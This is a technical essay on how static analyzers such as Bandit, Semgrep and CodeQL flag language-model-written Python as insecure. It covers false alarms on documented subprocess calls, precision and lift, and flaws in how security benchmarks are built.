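# Checking model-written code for vulnerabilities: keyword rules, context, and false alarms on documented system calls

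## What it means to score model-written code as insecure

A security check for model-written code takes a program from a language model and returns a verdict, usually "insecure" or "nothing found". Researchers run such checks over large batches of outputs to compare models. Companies run them before generated code reaches a product, and some systems pass the verdict back to the model so it can try again. Most of these checks are static analyzers, such as Bandit, Semgrep and CodeQL, which examine code without running it. Few people review the results. In *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation*, Firouzi and Ghafari (2026) surveyed nine papers on secure code generation from leading software engineering venues in 2025. Eight relied on static analyzers, and four of those included no manual inspection.

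Many analyzer verdicts come from pattern rules, which flag a program when its text or syntax matches a fixed form, such as a call to a function with a particular name. These rules can cause false alarms because ordinary, well-written programs call the same functions as dangerous ones.

Some checks for insecure code read only the model's output. The detector in *Purple Llama CYBERSECEVAL* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2023), built for Meta's benchmark of coding models, works this way. Other checks perform contextual evaluation, which also considers some or all of what surrounds the output (the prompt, the rest of the repository, and the machine and network where the code will run). *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (Lunghi, Djire and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to judge programs on one benchmark, and counted a program as secure if it had no vulnerability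 that someone could exploit in the context of its task. On another benchmark, it used a harness that starts the generated web application and attacks it, and the program counts as insecure if a single exploit succeeds.

A check f(x) that takes only the code x as input gives the same verdict wherever the code is deployed. If the code is harmless in one deployment and dangerous in another, that verdict is wrong about the danger in one of them. A more sophisticated rule can't fix this, because the missing information isn't in x.

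### Practice, vulnerability, malice

Whether a verdict is wrong depends on the question it was meant to answer, and the word "insecure" covers at least three.

An insecure practice is a way of writing code that is generally risky, whether or not anyone can exploit it in a particular program. Bhatt and colleagues designed their detector to find such practices and state that it does not try to identify specific vulnerabilities.

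An exploitable vulnerability is a narrower category than insecure code in general. It is a flaw that a stated attacker can use to cause harm in a stated deployment. Official definitions tend to require someone who could exploit the flaw. CERT/CC, a coordination center for software vulnerabilities, quotes three definitions from NIST, the US standards institute, two of which include the term "threat source". The CVE program, which catalogs publicly known vulnerabilities, also requires a negative effect on confidentiality, integrity or availability, according to a draft glossary preserved on The Mail Archive.

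Whether code is malicious depends on its purpose, which is hard to judge from the code itself. Bhatt and colleagues give the example of a script that encrypts a home directory, which the owner of the files might run for privacy and an extortionist might run as ransomware. They conclude that code alone is neither malicious nor benign, so they look for malice in the request. Their prompts ask for help with cyberattacks, and a separate judging step decides whether the model's reply would help an attacker.

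The three questions can have different answers for the same code. Competently written ransomware may contain no insecure practice, while a well-meant school project can be full of exploitable holes. A risky line in a script that nobody else can reach is an insecure practice but not an exploitable hole. Even careful authors can confuse these questions. Bhatt and colleagues designed a detector for insecure practices, but they report that models "suggested vulnerable code 30% of the time". The detector counted completions that matched its rules for risky practices and did not measure how many of those an attacker could have used.

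The labels on flags make it easier to mistake a flag for a confirmed vulnerability. Most analyzers tag a finding with a class from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a community list run by the US non-profit MITRE. MITRE's *About CWE* defines a weakness as a condition that "under certain circumstances" could contribute to vulnerabilities. The class names a type of flaw, whereas a particular flaw in a particular product gets a CVE identifier once it is publicly known, as OpenSSF's *Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE)* explains. One of several definitions in the NIST glossary's *weakness* entry is "Poor coding practices, as exemplified by CWEs". A flag that reads "CWE-78" therefore identifies the type of problem to look for, but doesn't establish whether the circumstances that could make it contribute to a vulnerability are present.

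### Two calls

CWE-78 is operating-system command injection, and two short Python calls show what the circumstances amount to.

```python
# Call A
subprocess.run(["systemctl", "status", "nginx"])

# Call B
subprocess.run("ping " + host, shell=True)
```

Call A checks whether the nginx web server is running on a Linux machine. Python starts the program `systemctl` and passes it two fixed words as arguments, without using a shell, the program that interprets typed command lines. Python's *subprocess* documentation states that the library never calls a shell implicitly, so code can safely pass even characters that have a special meaning to shells. It also recommends passing arguments as a list, as call A does. Call A is therefore a documented system call, meaning one that uses an operating-system, runtime or library interface as its official documentation describes.

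Call B checks whether another machine answers on the network. It appends a host name to "ping" and passes the resulting string to a shell. If `host` holds `example.org`, the shell runs one harmless command. If it holds `example.org; cat /etc/passwd`, the shell treats the semicolon as a separator between two commands and also prints the machine's list of user accounts. MITRE's *CWE-78* entry describes nearly the same program, with the lookup tool `nslookup` in place of `ping`. `shell=True` is also a documented option, but Python's documentation warns that the application is then responsible for quoting special characters.

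In security terms, the source is where untrusted data enters the program, such as a field in a web form. The sink is where that data can do harm, which in call B is the string passed to the shell. A sanitizer is a step between them that makes the data safe. Python's `shlex.quote` is one on the platforms that support it, because it quotes the host name so that the shell reads it as a single word. Between source and sink, the data crosses a trust boundary, which separates what the program's owner controls from what other people control. An attacker model is a description of who those other people are and what they can access.

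Cybersecurity Help's *CWE-77* page, which covers the parent class of command injection, lists three conditions: data arrives from an untrusted source, the application executes a string that contains it, and the attacker thereby gains a privilege or capability they did not already have. Call B always meets the second condition. Whether it meets the other two, and is therefore dangerous, depends on who chooses the host name.

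- If the programmer wrote the host name into the file, no outside data reaches the shell and there is nothing to inject.
- If an administrator types it at her own terminal, she could inject a second command, but she could also have typed that command directly. She gains nothing.
- If the same program runs with root privileges and an ordinary user types the host name, the user gains a great deal. MITRE gives an example of this kind, a file viewer for trainee administrators.
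- If a visitor to a public website supplies it, a stranger can run commands on the server (a sandbox might limit what those commands reach).

The text of call B is the same in all four cases. When a model writes a function that takes `host` as a parameter, its output often does not include the code that calls it, so the deciding fact is outside x.

Call A isn't safe against every attacker either. Python's documentation recommends giving a program's full path "for maximum reliability", but call A gives only the bare name `systemctl`, so the operating system has to search for it. Someone who can tamper with the search path could substitute their own program. That attacker already controls part of the machine, though, and most attacker models for a status check would exclude them.

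### Counting right and wrong flags

Measuring a check's accuracy requires an independent source of truth, called a security oracle. The oracle can be expert labels, security tests, a working exploit or a validated judge. Each program then falls into one of four cells, depending on whether the check flags it and whether the oracle finds it insecure. The counts here are invented for illustration.

| | Insecure (oracle) | Secure (oracle) | Total |
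|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16 true positives | 16 false positives | 32 |
| Not flagged | 4 false negatives | 64 true negatives | 68 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Precision is the share of flagged programs that are insecure, here 16 of 32, or 50%. Recall is the share of insecure programs that are flagged, 16 of 20, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of secure programs that are flagged, 16 of 80, or 20%. People often confuse the false positive rate with one minus precision, which is 50% here. Both count the same 16 false alarms, but the false positive rate divides them by the 80 secure programs, while one minus precision divides them by the 32 flagged programs.

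Precision also moves with the mix of programs. If p is the share that are insecure, r the recall and q the false positive rate, then

precision = r·p / (r·p + q·(1 − p)).

If r stays at 80% and q at 20%, but 60 of the 100 programs are insecure instead of 20, precision rises from 50% to about 86% even though the check is the same. A check can therefore have high precision without being able to tell insecure programs from secure ones. One that flagged programs at random would have a precision of about p, or about 80% on a batch where 80% of programs are insecure. Lunghi and colleagues treat a flag as informative only if flagged programs are insecure more often than programs in general.

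Everything above depends on the table's columns, which are less reliable than they look. Firouzi and Ghafari had reviewers label each program only for the CWE class that its task targeted, so a program in their "secure" column may still contain another weakness. Lunghi and colleagues gave two software engineers, with eight and seven years of experience, the same 50 programs and the same definition of "secure". The two agreed on 33 programs. One labeled 30 programs secure and the other 17, and the first was more lenient in 15 of their 17 disagreements. A check that flagged all 50 programs would have a precision of 40% by the lenient engineer's labels and 66% by the strict one's.

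Whether a flag counts as a true or false positive also depends on the oracle's criterion for insecure code. Suppose a rule flags call B when the programmer has written the host name into the file. The flag is a true positive if the criterion is an insecure practice, but a false positive if the criterion is a working exploit. A precision figure therefore means little without knowing the oracle's criterion.

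### Flag the habit or flag the hole

People disagree about which question a check *should* answer. Some want risky practices flagged wherever they appear, and their best argument is that code gets reused. A script with call B may be harmless on its author's laptop, but a colleague can paste the line into a web application next year, and the verdict "not exploitable here" does not carry over. Language models strengthen the argument because they produce code for people who may not read it closely. Bhatt and colleagues cite a study at Meta in which developers accepted 22% of a coding model's suggestions. They also found that models with better code quality scores tended to do worse on their insecure-coding tests, and they speculate that models which learn more from their training data also learn more of its bad habits. If so, a bad example that is harmless in its own public repository could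 affect code well beyond it. OpenStack's *subprocess_popen_with_shell_equals_true*, an early documentation page for Bandit, reflects this view. It calls starting a subprocess through a shell dangerous and identifies such calls by the `shell=True` parameter.

Others want flags only for code that somebody can exploit, because they worry that developers will stop paying attention to warnings. Lunghi and colleagues point out that a rule matches a pattern whether or not the task requires it, and that developers tend to ignore tools that raise many false alarms. MITRE describes a false positive as a warning without "any security consequences" or any need for code changes. A flag on call B in a private script arguably fits that description, unless a possible future reader counts as a reason to change the code.

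Python's developers had this argument about their own documentation, at a time when the `subprocess` pages had red warning boxes throughout. Coghlan (2011), in *Consistent documentation practices for security concerns and considerations*, proposed gathering such warnings into one section per module and pointing to it with a line of text beside each affected function. Ezio Melotti replied that people go straight to the function they need, try to figure out the example and read the text only if that fails, so they might miss a simple link in the text. Coghlan acknowledged the point but answered that the warnings were excessive for many uses of such modules, "private scripts with no untrusted user input". Smith (2014), in *Remove the warning-soup from the subprocess documentation*, gathered the warnings into a single security section in May 2014. Eleven days later Rebert (2014), in *os.popen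 & os.system lack shell-related security warnings*, cited CWE-78 and asked for warning boxes on two older functions that also run shell commands. As a compromise, the current page has a short note beside the `shell` option that refers the reader to the security section.

Both views of call B are reasonable, and a check could serve either if whoever publishes the score states which question it answers. The argument from reuse is much weaker for flagging call A. Even in a public web server, call A would still query only nginx, because no outside value enters it. Someone might later replace "nginx" with a variable, and a hostile value could then perhaps pass as an unwanted option to `systemctl` (MITRE lists this separately, as argument injection), but no shell would interpret a semicolon as the start of a new command. Semgrep's *Command injection prevention for Python* guide even labels a list-style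 call with user input in it "not vulnerable". For CWE-78, MITRE recommends replacing functions that pass a single string to a shell with functions that take separate arguments. A rule that flags every `subprocess` call would therefore flag both call B and its recommended repair.

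## How pattern rules decide, and why they flag documented system calls

Bandit has two rules that together flag nearly every `subprocess` call, one for calls that use a shell and one for calls that don't. Bandit's developers did this on purpose, for reasons that concern how much of a program a rule can use and who was supposed to read the flags.

The simplest rules match characters, others match syntax, and the most elaborate follow a value through the program. The verdicts on calls A and B (the nginx status check and the ping through a shell) vary with the kind of rule, and a more elaborate rule doesn't always give a better verdict.

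### Searching the text

A text rule looks for a fixed string or for any string that fits a regular expression. Around 2000, security scanners for C such as ITS4 and Flawfinder searched source files for risky functions. The standard example is `strcpy`, which copies text into memory without checking that there is room for it. Many `strcpy` calls are harmless because the programmer knows the text is short, but a rule that matches only the name flags those too. Later scanners for malicious packages used the same approach to look for calls that start processes or open network connections, which plenty of legitimate packages also make.

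A search for `subprocess.run` matches both call A and call B. It also matches a comment warning against `subprocess.run`, because a text search treats code and comments alike. A search for `shell=True` works much better here because it matches only call B. It would miss `shell = True`, with spaces, and the equivalent `shell=1`, but a more careful pattern could catch both.

Text rules have an advantage when code is incomplete, as model output often is. In *DeVAIC*, Cotroneo, De Luca and Liguori (2024) built a scanner for model-written Python out of regular expressions. They collected 240 vulnerable snippets from two published datasets, replaced the variable names with standard ones, and compared pairs of snippets to find the longest sequence each pair shared. They derived rules for 35 CWE classes from these sequences. The scanner takes 0.14 seconds per snippet on average, and they report an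 F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 94%.

Cotroneo and colleagues' motivating example is a snippet that calls `yaml.load` without the line `import yaml`. The function reads the YAML data format and can execute commands hidden in the data. CodeQL, Bandit and a third analyzer, PyT, reported nothing, and Semgrep also missed the call. A Python file with a missing import still parses normally, so the misses can't be fully explained by Cotroneo and colleagues' argument that tools like Bandit can't build a syntax tree from incomplete code. The missing line also removes the information that `yaml` refers to the PyYAML library, and a rule may depend on that information, although a regular expression for `yaml.load` does not.

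The same snippet also shows the weakness of text rules. The prompt specifies a payload from a request, but the code stores the payload as a fixed string (a product called iPhone and a quantity of 10) that nobody outside the program can change. Cotroneo and colleagues count the lack of a Semgrep alert as a false negative. That is fair when judging whether `yaml.load` is an insecure practice, but not when judging whether anyone can exploit this program as written.

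### Reading the syntax tree

According to PyCQA, the group that maintains Bandit, the tool builds an abstract syntax tree from each file and runs its rules on the tree's nodes. Every call, argument and operator is a separate node, and the tree omits spacing and comments. Bandit also undoes renaming before it checks anything. OpenStack's *blacklist_imports*, an early documentation page, gives the example of a module called `evil`, which Bandit flags even when a program imports it under the name `good`.

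Bandit's published source contains six rules about starting processes, numbered B602 to B607. They rely mainly on three lists of function names: five functions from `subprocess`, 14 that always use a shell, and 17 that never do.

Bandit's rule B603 flags any call to one of the five `subprocess` functions that doesn't use a shell. Bandit's *B603* page states that such a call "is not vulnerable to shell injection attacks" but advises taking care that the input is valid. The rule gives every match low severity, high confidence and the label CWE-78, the class for command injection. The page's example of a flagged call is `subprocess.check_output(['/bin/ls', '-l'])`, which lists a directory and takes no input.

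B603 therefore flags Call A. B607 flags it too, because `systemctl` isn't a full path, and B404 flags the line `import subprocess` above it. Bandit's *blacklist_imports* gives B404's advice as "Consider possible security implications associated with these modules." B602 flags Call B with high severity and high confidence, and B404 flags the import there as well. The harmless program thus gets three flags and the dangerous one gets two, so anyone who counts flags and ignores severity will rank the harmless program as more dangerous.

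Bandit's "high confidence" label on call A seems to mean only that the code fits the rule's description, and call A clearly does start a process without a shell. The label is odd by Semgrep's definition of confidence, which is a rule's ability to detect true positives.

B602's documentation also lists low severity for a plain fixed string, medium for a fixed string with wildcards and high for a string the program computes, but the code implements only low and high. A fixed command with a wildcard, such as `/bin/ls *`, gets low. Anything other than a literal string gets high, including the documentation's example, `'/bin/ls %s' % ('something',)`, which always produces the same harmless command.

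### Patterns shaped like code

Semgrep's rules resemble the code they look for. Semgrep's *python.lang.security.audit.subprocess-shell-true.subprocess-shell-true* has two patterns:

```yaml
- pattern: subprocess.$FUNC(..., shell=True, ...)
- pattern-not: subprocess.$FUNC("...", shell=True, ...)
```

`$FUNC` stands for any function name, the bare dots for any arguments, and the dots in quotation marks for any fixed string. The rule flags every `subprocess` call with `shell=True` unless the command is a fixed string. It passes call A and flags call B with severity ERROR, which corresponds to "High" in Semgrep's *Understand severities*.

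The Semgrep rule's metadata lists Bandit's B602 as its source, but the two rules treat fixed strings differently. Bandit flags `subprocess.call("echo 'hello'", shell=True)` with the message that it "seems safe, but may be changed in the future". Semgrep's test file marks the same line as acceptable. Bandit's rule thus flags the habit of using `shell=True` even where there is no vulnerability, and Semgrep's does not.

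Semgrep's rule is more selective, but its labels deserve some suspicion because whoever writes a rule also sets its labels. Semgrep's contributor guide assigns a low likelihood of exploitation to rules that merely search for a dangerous function, such as `eval`. The shell rule is one of these, yet its metadata rates the likelihood as high. One of the calls that its test file marks for flagging builds a `grep` command from `sys.argv[1]`, the first word a user types after the program's name. A user who injects a command there usually gains nothing, because they can already run commands at their own terminal.

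The suggested fix replaces the text `shell=True` with `shell=False`. In call B, this would stop the warning but break the program on Linux, where Python would look for a program whose name is the entire string "ping example.org". The message for a different rule, Semgrep's *python.aws-lambda.security.dangerous-subprocess-use.dangerous-subprocess-use*, includes the missing step of splitting the command into a list when no shell is used.

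The table below shows the results of applying the published rules to six calls. Each call starts with `subprocess.`, and the table omits Bandit's flag on the import, which all six programs would get.

| Call | Text search for `shell=True` | Bandit, B602 to B607 | Semgrep's shell rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| `run(["systemctl", "status", "nginx"])` (call A) | no match | B603 low, B607 low | no flag |
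| `run("ping " + host, shell=True)` (call B) | match | B602 high | ERROR |
| `run("ping example.org", shell=True)` | match | B602 low, B607 low | no flag |
| `run("ping " + shlex.quote(host), shell=True)` | match | B602 high | ERROR |
| `run(["ping", host])` | no match | B603 low, B607 low | no flag |
| `run(args="ping " + host, shell=True)` | match | no flag | ERROR |

In the fourth row, `shlex.quote` sanitizes the host name, but no verdict changes because none of these rules checks for sanitizers. The fifth row shows the fix that MITRE recommends for call B, and Bandit gives it the same two flags as call A. The call in the last row does exactly what call B does, but neither B602 nor B603 flags it. B602 checks only calls with at least one positional argument, so it misses this one, which passes the command by name. B603 skips the call because it uses a shell.

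### Following the data

More elaborate analyzers follow values through the program. Lunghi and colleagues describe CodeQL as storing code in a relational database and analyzing how data flows across functions. A query for injection flaws typically specifies sources, sinks and sanitizers. The analyzer marks data from a source as tainted, follows it through assignments and calls, and raises an alert if the data reaches a sink without passing a sanitizer.

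Such a query should not flag call A, whose arguments are all fixed words. Whether it flags call B depends on the surrounding code. The analyzer can report a path from source to sink if a web handler in the same project passes a form field to `host`, but no such path exists if the only caller passes the fixed string "example.org". If the host name goes through `shlex.quote` first, the alert disappears, provided the query lists that function as a sanitizer.

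Semgrep also offers this kind of analysis, as "taint mode". Its rule for AWS Lambda, Amazon's service for running single functions in the cloud, fires only when data from the function's `event` object reaches a `subprocess` call. The rule's message describes the default of running without a shell as secure, but Bandit's B603 flags `subprocess` calls that run without a shell.

Trail of Bits, a security firm, advises rule writers to prefer taint mode because the pattern `eval($X)` matches both `eval(user_input)` and `eval("safe_literal")`. But rule writers can also exempt fixed strings from a pattern rule, as Semgrep's shell rule does. Taint mode helps more with variables, where a simple pattern can't distinguish a value the programmer chose from one an untrusted user sent.

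Data-flow analysis still covers only the code, not the program's privileges, who can reach the web form, or the task the author had to carry out. Semgrep's guide rates a flow from an environment variable to a dangerous call as medium in likelihood because the source is a problem only "under certain conditions", and those conditions lie outside the file.

### Why documented calls get flagged

Much of the over-flagging comes from rating a function's danger by its name. Python's `asyncio` library can also start processes, but none of Bandit's three lists include its functions. As a result, `asyncio.create_subprocess_shell("ping " + host)` matches none of the six rules even though it has the same vulnerability as call B, while call A matches two. Bandit treats imports similarly, assigning high severity to any import of `ftplib`, Python's client for the unencrypted FTP protocol, whether the program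 sends passwords with it or downloads a public file.

Rules also fire because they can't establish where an argument comes from. Ruff, another Python analyzer, has its own version of B603, and Astral's *subprocess-without-shell-equals-true (S603)* lists false positives as a known problem because "it is difficult to determine whether the passed arguments have been validated". That is a good reason to flag `run(["ping", host])`, but a weak one to flag call A, where all the arguments are fixed strings. B603's condition never checks the arguments, so this false alarm is a design choice, not a limit of static analysis. The rule could exempt calls made entirely of fixed strings with little downside.

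Even a rule that checked every argument wouldn't take the task into account. Someone who asks a model for a script that reports whether nginx is running is asking for call A or something close to it. At its most sensitive setting, Bandit will flag almost any solution that uses the listed functions. A benchmark of system administration tasks will then produce more flags than one of sorting exercises, even if a model solves both perfectly. Lunghi and colleagues found a case where a Semgrep rule flags a network binding that the task's specification requires.

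Model outputs often leave out a function's callers, which makes the problem worse. In a full repository, an analyzer could check every caller of a function `check(host)` and find that they all pass fixed names. When `check` appears alone, a data-flow rule can either treat every parameter as a possible source, which flags call B wherever it appears, or ignore parameters, which lets call B pass even when the missing caller is a public web form. Semgrep's guide permits rules of the first kind but assigns them low likelihood, since function arguments "may or may not be tainted". Data-flow analysis therefore loses much of its advantage on the short snippets that make up many benchmarks.

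Some rules are meant to list code for human review, not to decide whether it is vulnerable. Bandit's documentation describes the pattern behind B606, which covers functions such as `os.execv`, as "generally safe", and justifies the rule on the grounds that penetration testers may want to track where a program makes external calls. A complete list is useful to them because checking 30 process launches by hand takes far less time than reading 30,000 lines. Semgrep has a category of "audit" rules for the same readers and warns that such low-confidence rules produce many false positives. Its *#audit* page describes the findings of such rule sets as potential issues "that require additional review".

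Semgrep's `python.lang.security.audit.dangerous-asyncio-shell-audit.dangerous-asyncio-shell-audit` rule, for example, covers the `asyncio` calls that Bandit's lists omit. It flags a call when the command isn't a fixed string, with a message to check that no outsider controls the command. The function suggested in the message, `shlex.escape()`, doesn't exist in Python. The correct one is `shlex.quote()`.

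Without an auditor, these flags confuse people. Wilk (2015), in *Bug#794084*, reported to the Debian project that Bandit had flagged `subprocess.call("eggs")` with the words "subprocess call without a subshell". He had no idea what was wrong with the code, and he pointed out that adding a shell, which the message seemed to recommend, would make no sense for security. Bandit's current message is clearer because it mentions checking for untrusted input, but the rule still fires on calls that have no input. Companies that run many analyzers can end up writing down the exceptions themselves. GitLab's *Static Analysis Group Defined False Positives* lists rule numbers with the situations in which a finding counts as false, including an entry for a CWE-78 rule from gosec, a Go analyzer.

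Research on model-written code often counts analyzer flags without auditing the flagged code. In *LLM-CSEC*, Shahid, Ahmed and Ranjan (2025) gave 84 prompts to ten older models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, and used reports from CodeQL, Snyk Code and CodeShield to quantify how secure the resulting C and C++ code was. They define a vulnerability as a flaw that could expose sensitive information or let an attacker exploit the code, but an analyzer's report doesn't establish that either is possible.

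Lunghi and colleagues gave models the 225 rules in their snapshot of Semgrep's `p/security-audit` set as guidance during generation. They scored more carefully, measuring security separately. They also set Bandit to report only findings of medium or higher severity and confidence, which removes every flag on call A.

That threshold can determine whether a repair counts as an improvement. PromSec, a repair system that Lunghi and colleagues tested for comparison, tries to reduce the number of distinct CWE classes in Bandit's unfiltered output. Replacing call B with `run(["ping", host])` closes the shell injection hole but doesn't reduce that number, because B603 and B607 are also labeled CWE-78.

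A fixed list of sources and sinks can't fully define a leak, because what counts as one depends on what the application is for. Lunghi and colleagues cite research on FlowDroid, an analyzer for Android apps, which found both false alarms and missed flaws because fixed lists don't account for the application's domain. A navigation app has to send the phone's location to a server, but a flashlight app that does so is probably spying on the phone's owner, even though the source and sink are the same. To judge both apps correctly, an analyzer would need a separate list for each type of app or a description of what the app is supposed to do.

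Pattern rules are still useful. They are fast enough for Lunghi and colleagues to run Semgrep after every completed line of generated code, as long as the partial program parses. They give the same result each time, and every alert comes with a line number and a rule that anyone can look up and dispute. The oddities in B602 can be found by reading a few dozen lines of published Python, while similar oddities in the judgment of a language model or a tired reviewer would be much harder to find.

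### Danger without a keyword

The false alarms would be easier to accept if the rules caught most of the dangerous code, but many flaws involve no suspicious call. Consider a web application that shows customers their invoices:

```python
@app.get("/invoices/<int:invoice_id>")
def show_invoice(invoice_id):
    return db.get_invoice(invoice_id)
```

If nothing else checks who is making the request, any visitor can change the number in the address and read someone else's invoice. Each line of the code is ordinary, but none checks that the invoice belongs to the person who requested it. A rule could look for that check only if its author knew what it looks like in this application and that invoices are private. The same code would be correct on a public register of government spending.

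Lunghi and colleagues say that pattern rules can't detect missing authorization checks, flaws in business logic, or vulnerabilities that depend on runtime behavior. On one of their benchmarks, where many weaknesses have no syntactic pattern, Semgrep and Bandit flagged at most 5.6% of the working but insecure programs.

Sometimes vulnerable source code looks careful. Shahid and colleagues reproduce an example from MITRE in which a C program reads a password, uses it to connect to a mainframe and then overwrites it in memory with `memset`. Nothing reads that memory afterwards, so an optimizing compiler may remove the overwrite, which leaves the password in memory. Whether this happens depends on the compiler and its settings, which aren't in the source file. A keyword rule that flagged every call to `memset` would also flag the many harmless calls in C programs.

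## How often the flags are right, and what errors do to a benchmark score

Four measurements published between 2023 and 2026 compare flags on model-written code with some independent standard. The share of correct flags ranges from 39% to 96%, excluding one analyzer that raised only two flags. The spread seems to come less from analyzer quality than from how each study defined insecure code and where it got its programs.

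The oldest figure is the 96% precision that Bhatt and colleagues reported in December 2023 for the detector in Meta's benchmark, which had 189 patterns for 50 CWE classes in eight programming languages. They measured this, and a recall of 79%, by labeling 50 completions per language by hand. The detector looks for insecure practices, so they presumably labeled the completions by the same criterion. High precision is easier to reach on that criterion, because a program that matches a `strcpy` rule almost always uses `strcpy`.

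Bhatt and colleagues also built the tests from the same detector's matches in open-source code. In the autocomplete version, the model received the ten lines before the match and had to continue them. In the instruction version, another language model rewrote the surrounding code as a request. The detector then scored the tested model's output.

This circular selection affects the score in two ways. First, a weakness that no pattern covers never becomes a test, so the hand-labeled completions came from situations the detector already had a rule for, and its recall on ordinary code is probably below 79%. Second, if a pattern matches a harmless call in a public repository, the benchmark creates a test where that call is the natural next line, and a model that writes it fails.

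Bhatt and colleagues knew that a model could pass the security test by writing useless code, so they added a quality score based on how closely the completion resembles the original code. But the original code contains the line that the detector flagged, so a model that reproduces that line raises its quality score and fails the security test. This may partly explain their finding that models with better quality scores did worse on security.

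### Totals that agree by accident

Firouzi and Ghafari took Python programs that GPT-4o had written for an earlier study, in which the model criticized and revised its own output. They kept 108 tasks aimed at the CWE Top 25, MITRE's list of the most dangerous weaknesses, with ten programs for each task. One reviewer labeled all 1,080 programs. A second reviewer independently labeled one program per task, and the two agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.94. On this scale, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

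The reviewers found 61% of the programs secure, while Semgrep passed 60% and CodeQL passed 80%. Semgrep's pass rate was close to the reviewers', but Firouzi and Ghafari state that only 65% of its "reports" and 61% of CodeQL's matched the reviewers' labels. A report here is one tool's verdict on one program, including a verdict of "nothing found", so these percentages measure overall agreement with the labels, not precision. A check that never flagged anything would also have matched the labels 61% of the time.

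The agreement figures also conflict with the precision and recall in the same paper. With 39% of the programs insecure, there are about 421 insecure programs and 659 secure ones. Semgrep's recall of 54% and precision of 52% imply 227 correct flags, 194 misses and 210 false alarms, for an agreement of 63%. CodeQL's recall of 34% and precision of 67% imply 143 correct flags, 278 misses and about 70 false alarms, for an agreement of 68%. These counts match the shares of programs flagged, 40% for Semgrep and 20% for CodeQL, so the mistake is probably in the stated agreement. Rounding can't explain the difference, and the recalculated counts reverse the order of the tools, with CodeQL agreeing with the reviewers more often than Semgrep.

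Semgrep's total was nearly right because its 194 misses almost canceled its 210 false alarms. The two numbers won't necessarily be close on another set of tasks. If half the prompts asked for system administration scripts, the false alarms would probably rise, but there is no reason to expect the misses to rise too.

Some of the 210 may not be false alarms, because the labels cover only each task's target weakness. Both tools often reported other classes of weakness, and nobody checked whether those reports were right.

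### A share of flags or a share of secure programs

In *A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation*, Dai, Xu and Tao (2025) compared three analyzers with two language models acting as judges. They checked by hand a random sample of programs written by Mistral after it had been trained to write safer code with a fine-tuning method called SVEN. Their text gives the sample size as 44, but every row of their results adds up to 42, with 21 insecure programs and 21 secure ones.

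| Check | Insecure programs flagged (of 21) | Secure programs flagged (of 21) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 2 | 0 | 100% |
| Bearer | 9 | 6 | 60% |
| Bandit | 3 | 2 | 60% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 20 | 18 | 53% |
| Llama3.3-70B | 21 | 21 | 50% |

Dai and colleagues describe the language models as having a high false positive rate, "nearly 50%". That number fits the share of flags that were wrong, which is 18 of 38 for Qwen and 21 of 42 for Llama. The false positive rate is the share of secure programs that were flagged, which is 86% for Qwen and 100% for Llama. Someone who reads "nearly 50%" as a false positive rate will think that Llama cleared about half of the secure programs. In fact, it flagged every program, secure or not, so its verdicts contained no information about which programs were secure.

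The analyzers' rates are rough because the sample is small. CodeQL raised no false alarms on 21 secure programs, but a tool with an actual false positive rate of 13% would also raise none about one time in twenty. Chance is a less likely explanation for CodeQL's low recall.

On the full datasets, CodeQL rated nearly 100% of every model's programs secure. Scores from Bearer and Bandit were typically about 25 percentage points lower, and the two tools sometimes gave opposite results on whether a repair method helped. When Dai and colleagues applied the repair system PromSec to GPT-4o on a set of 1,140 Python tasks, Bearer's security score rose from 64.0% to 68.6%, while Bandit's fell from 74.8% to 74.5%.

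The labels are also open to dispute. Dai and colleagues illustrate CodeQL's misses with a task to run "the provided backup shell script" and log the result. The generated program calls `subprocess.run(['bash', script_name])`, and they count this as command injection because nothing checks the script for malicious commands. But the task is to run the script that the caller supplies so, as with call B, the danger depends on who the caller is. If the caller is an administrator running her own backup script, CodeQL was right not to flag the call. This example comes from a different model and isn't one of the 42 programs, but if those programs were labelled by the same standard, some of the recorded misses may be correct verdicts.

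### Base rate and lift

The base rate is the share of all programs in a set that are insecure. Lift is precision divided by the base rate, and it measures how much a flag raises the odds-on guess that a program is insecure. It also has a second form:

lift = precision / base rate = recall / flagged share

A lift of 1 means flagged programs are insecure as often as programs in general, as with Llama's verdicts above. Lift exceeds 1 only when recall exceeds the false positive rate, because the share of programs flagged is a weighted average of the two. In Firouzi and Ghafari's data, Semgrep has a lift of 1.3 and CodeQL 1.7.

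Lunghi and colleagues checked flags from Semgrep and Bandit on three Python benchmarks, each with a security oracle that doesn't depend on either analyzer. They counted only working programs and treated a program as flagged if either tool raised an alert. The counts below are reconstructed from their percentages for DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, the strongest model they tested. The counts pool three runs of the same tasks, so the programs aren't fully independent.

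| Benchmark | Oracle | Insecure, flagged | Insecure, not flagged | Secure, flagged | Secure, not flagged | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecEvalPlus | security tests | 9 | 206 | 3 | 129 | 1.21 |
| BaxBench | working exploits | 22 | 46 | 35 | 63 | 0.94 |
| RiskyPy | language-model judge | 90 | 6 | 99 | 16 | 1.05 |

On BaxBench, the analyzers flagged 35 of 98 secure applications (36%) and 22 of 68 exploitable ones (32%). The gap is too small to suggest that a flag is a sign of safety, but it doesn't support treating one as a sign of danger either. The most frequent alert is for a server that listens on 0.0.0.0, meaning all of the machine's network addresses. The specification requires this so that the tests can reach the application inside its container. An application can therefore be flagged for following the specification, whether or not it has a vulnerability elsewhere.

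On RiskyPy, the analyzers flagged 90 of the 96 insecure programs but also 99 of the 115 secure ones, a false positive rate of 86%. Labeling errors by the judge may account for part of that rate. The judge's labels matched those of two human engineers on 74% and 72% of a 50-program sample, and on about 85% of the programs where the engineers agreed with each other. Random labeling errors would make the flag rates for secure and insecure programs look more similar than they are, so the flags may be somewhat more informative than they appear.

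RiskyPy's task selection is a bigger problem. The benchmark includes a task only if Bandit or Semgrep flagged a strong trial model's solution to it. Suppose a model solves 1,000 tasks and 200 of the solutions are insecure. A check flags 100 of those and 80 of the 800 secure solutions. Its precision is 56% against a base rate of 20%, a lift of 2.8, which is quite useful. If someone then builds a benchmark from the 180 flagged tasks and another model solves them in much the same way, the check flags all 180 solutions. Recall and the false positive rate are both 100%, the base rate is 56%, and the lift drops to 1, although the check hasn't changed.

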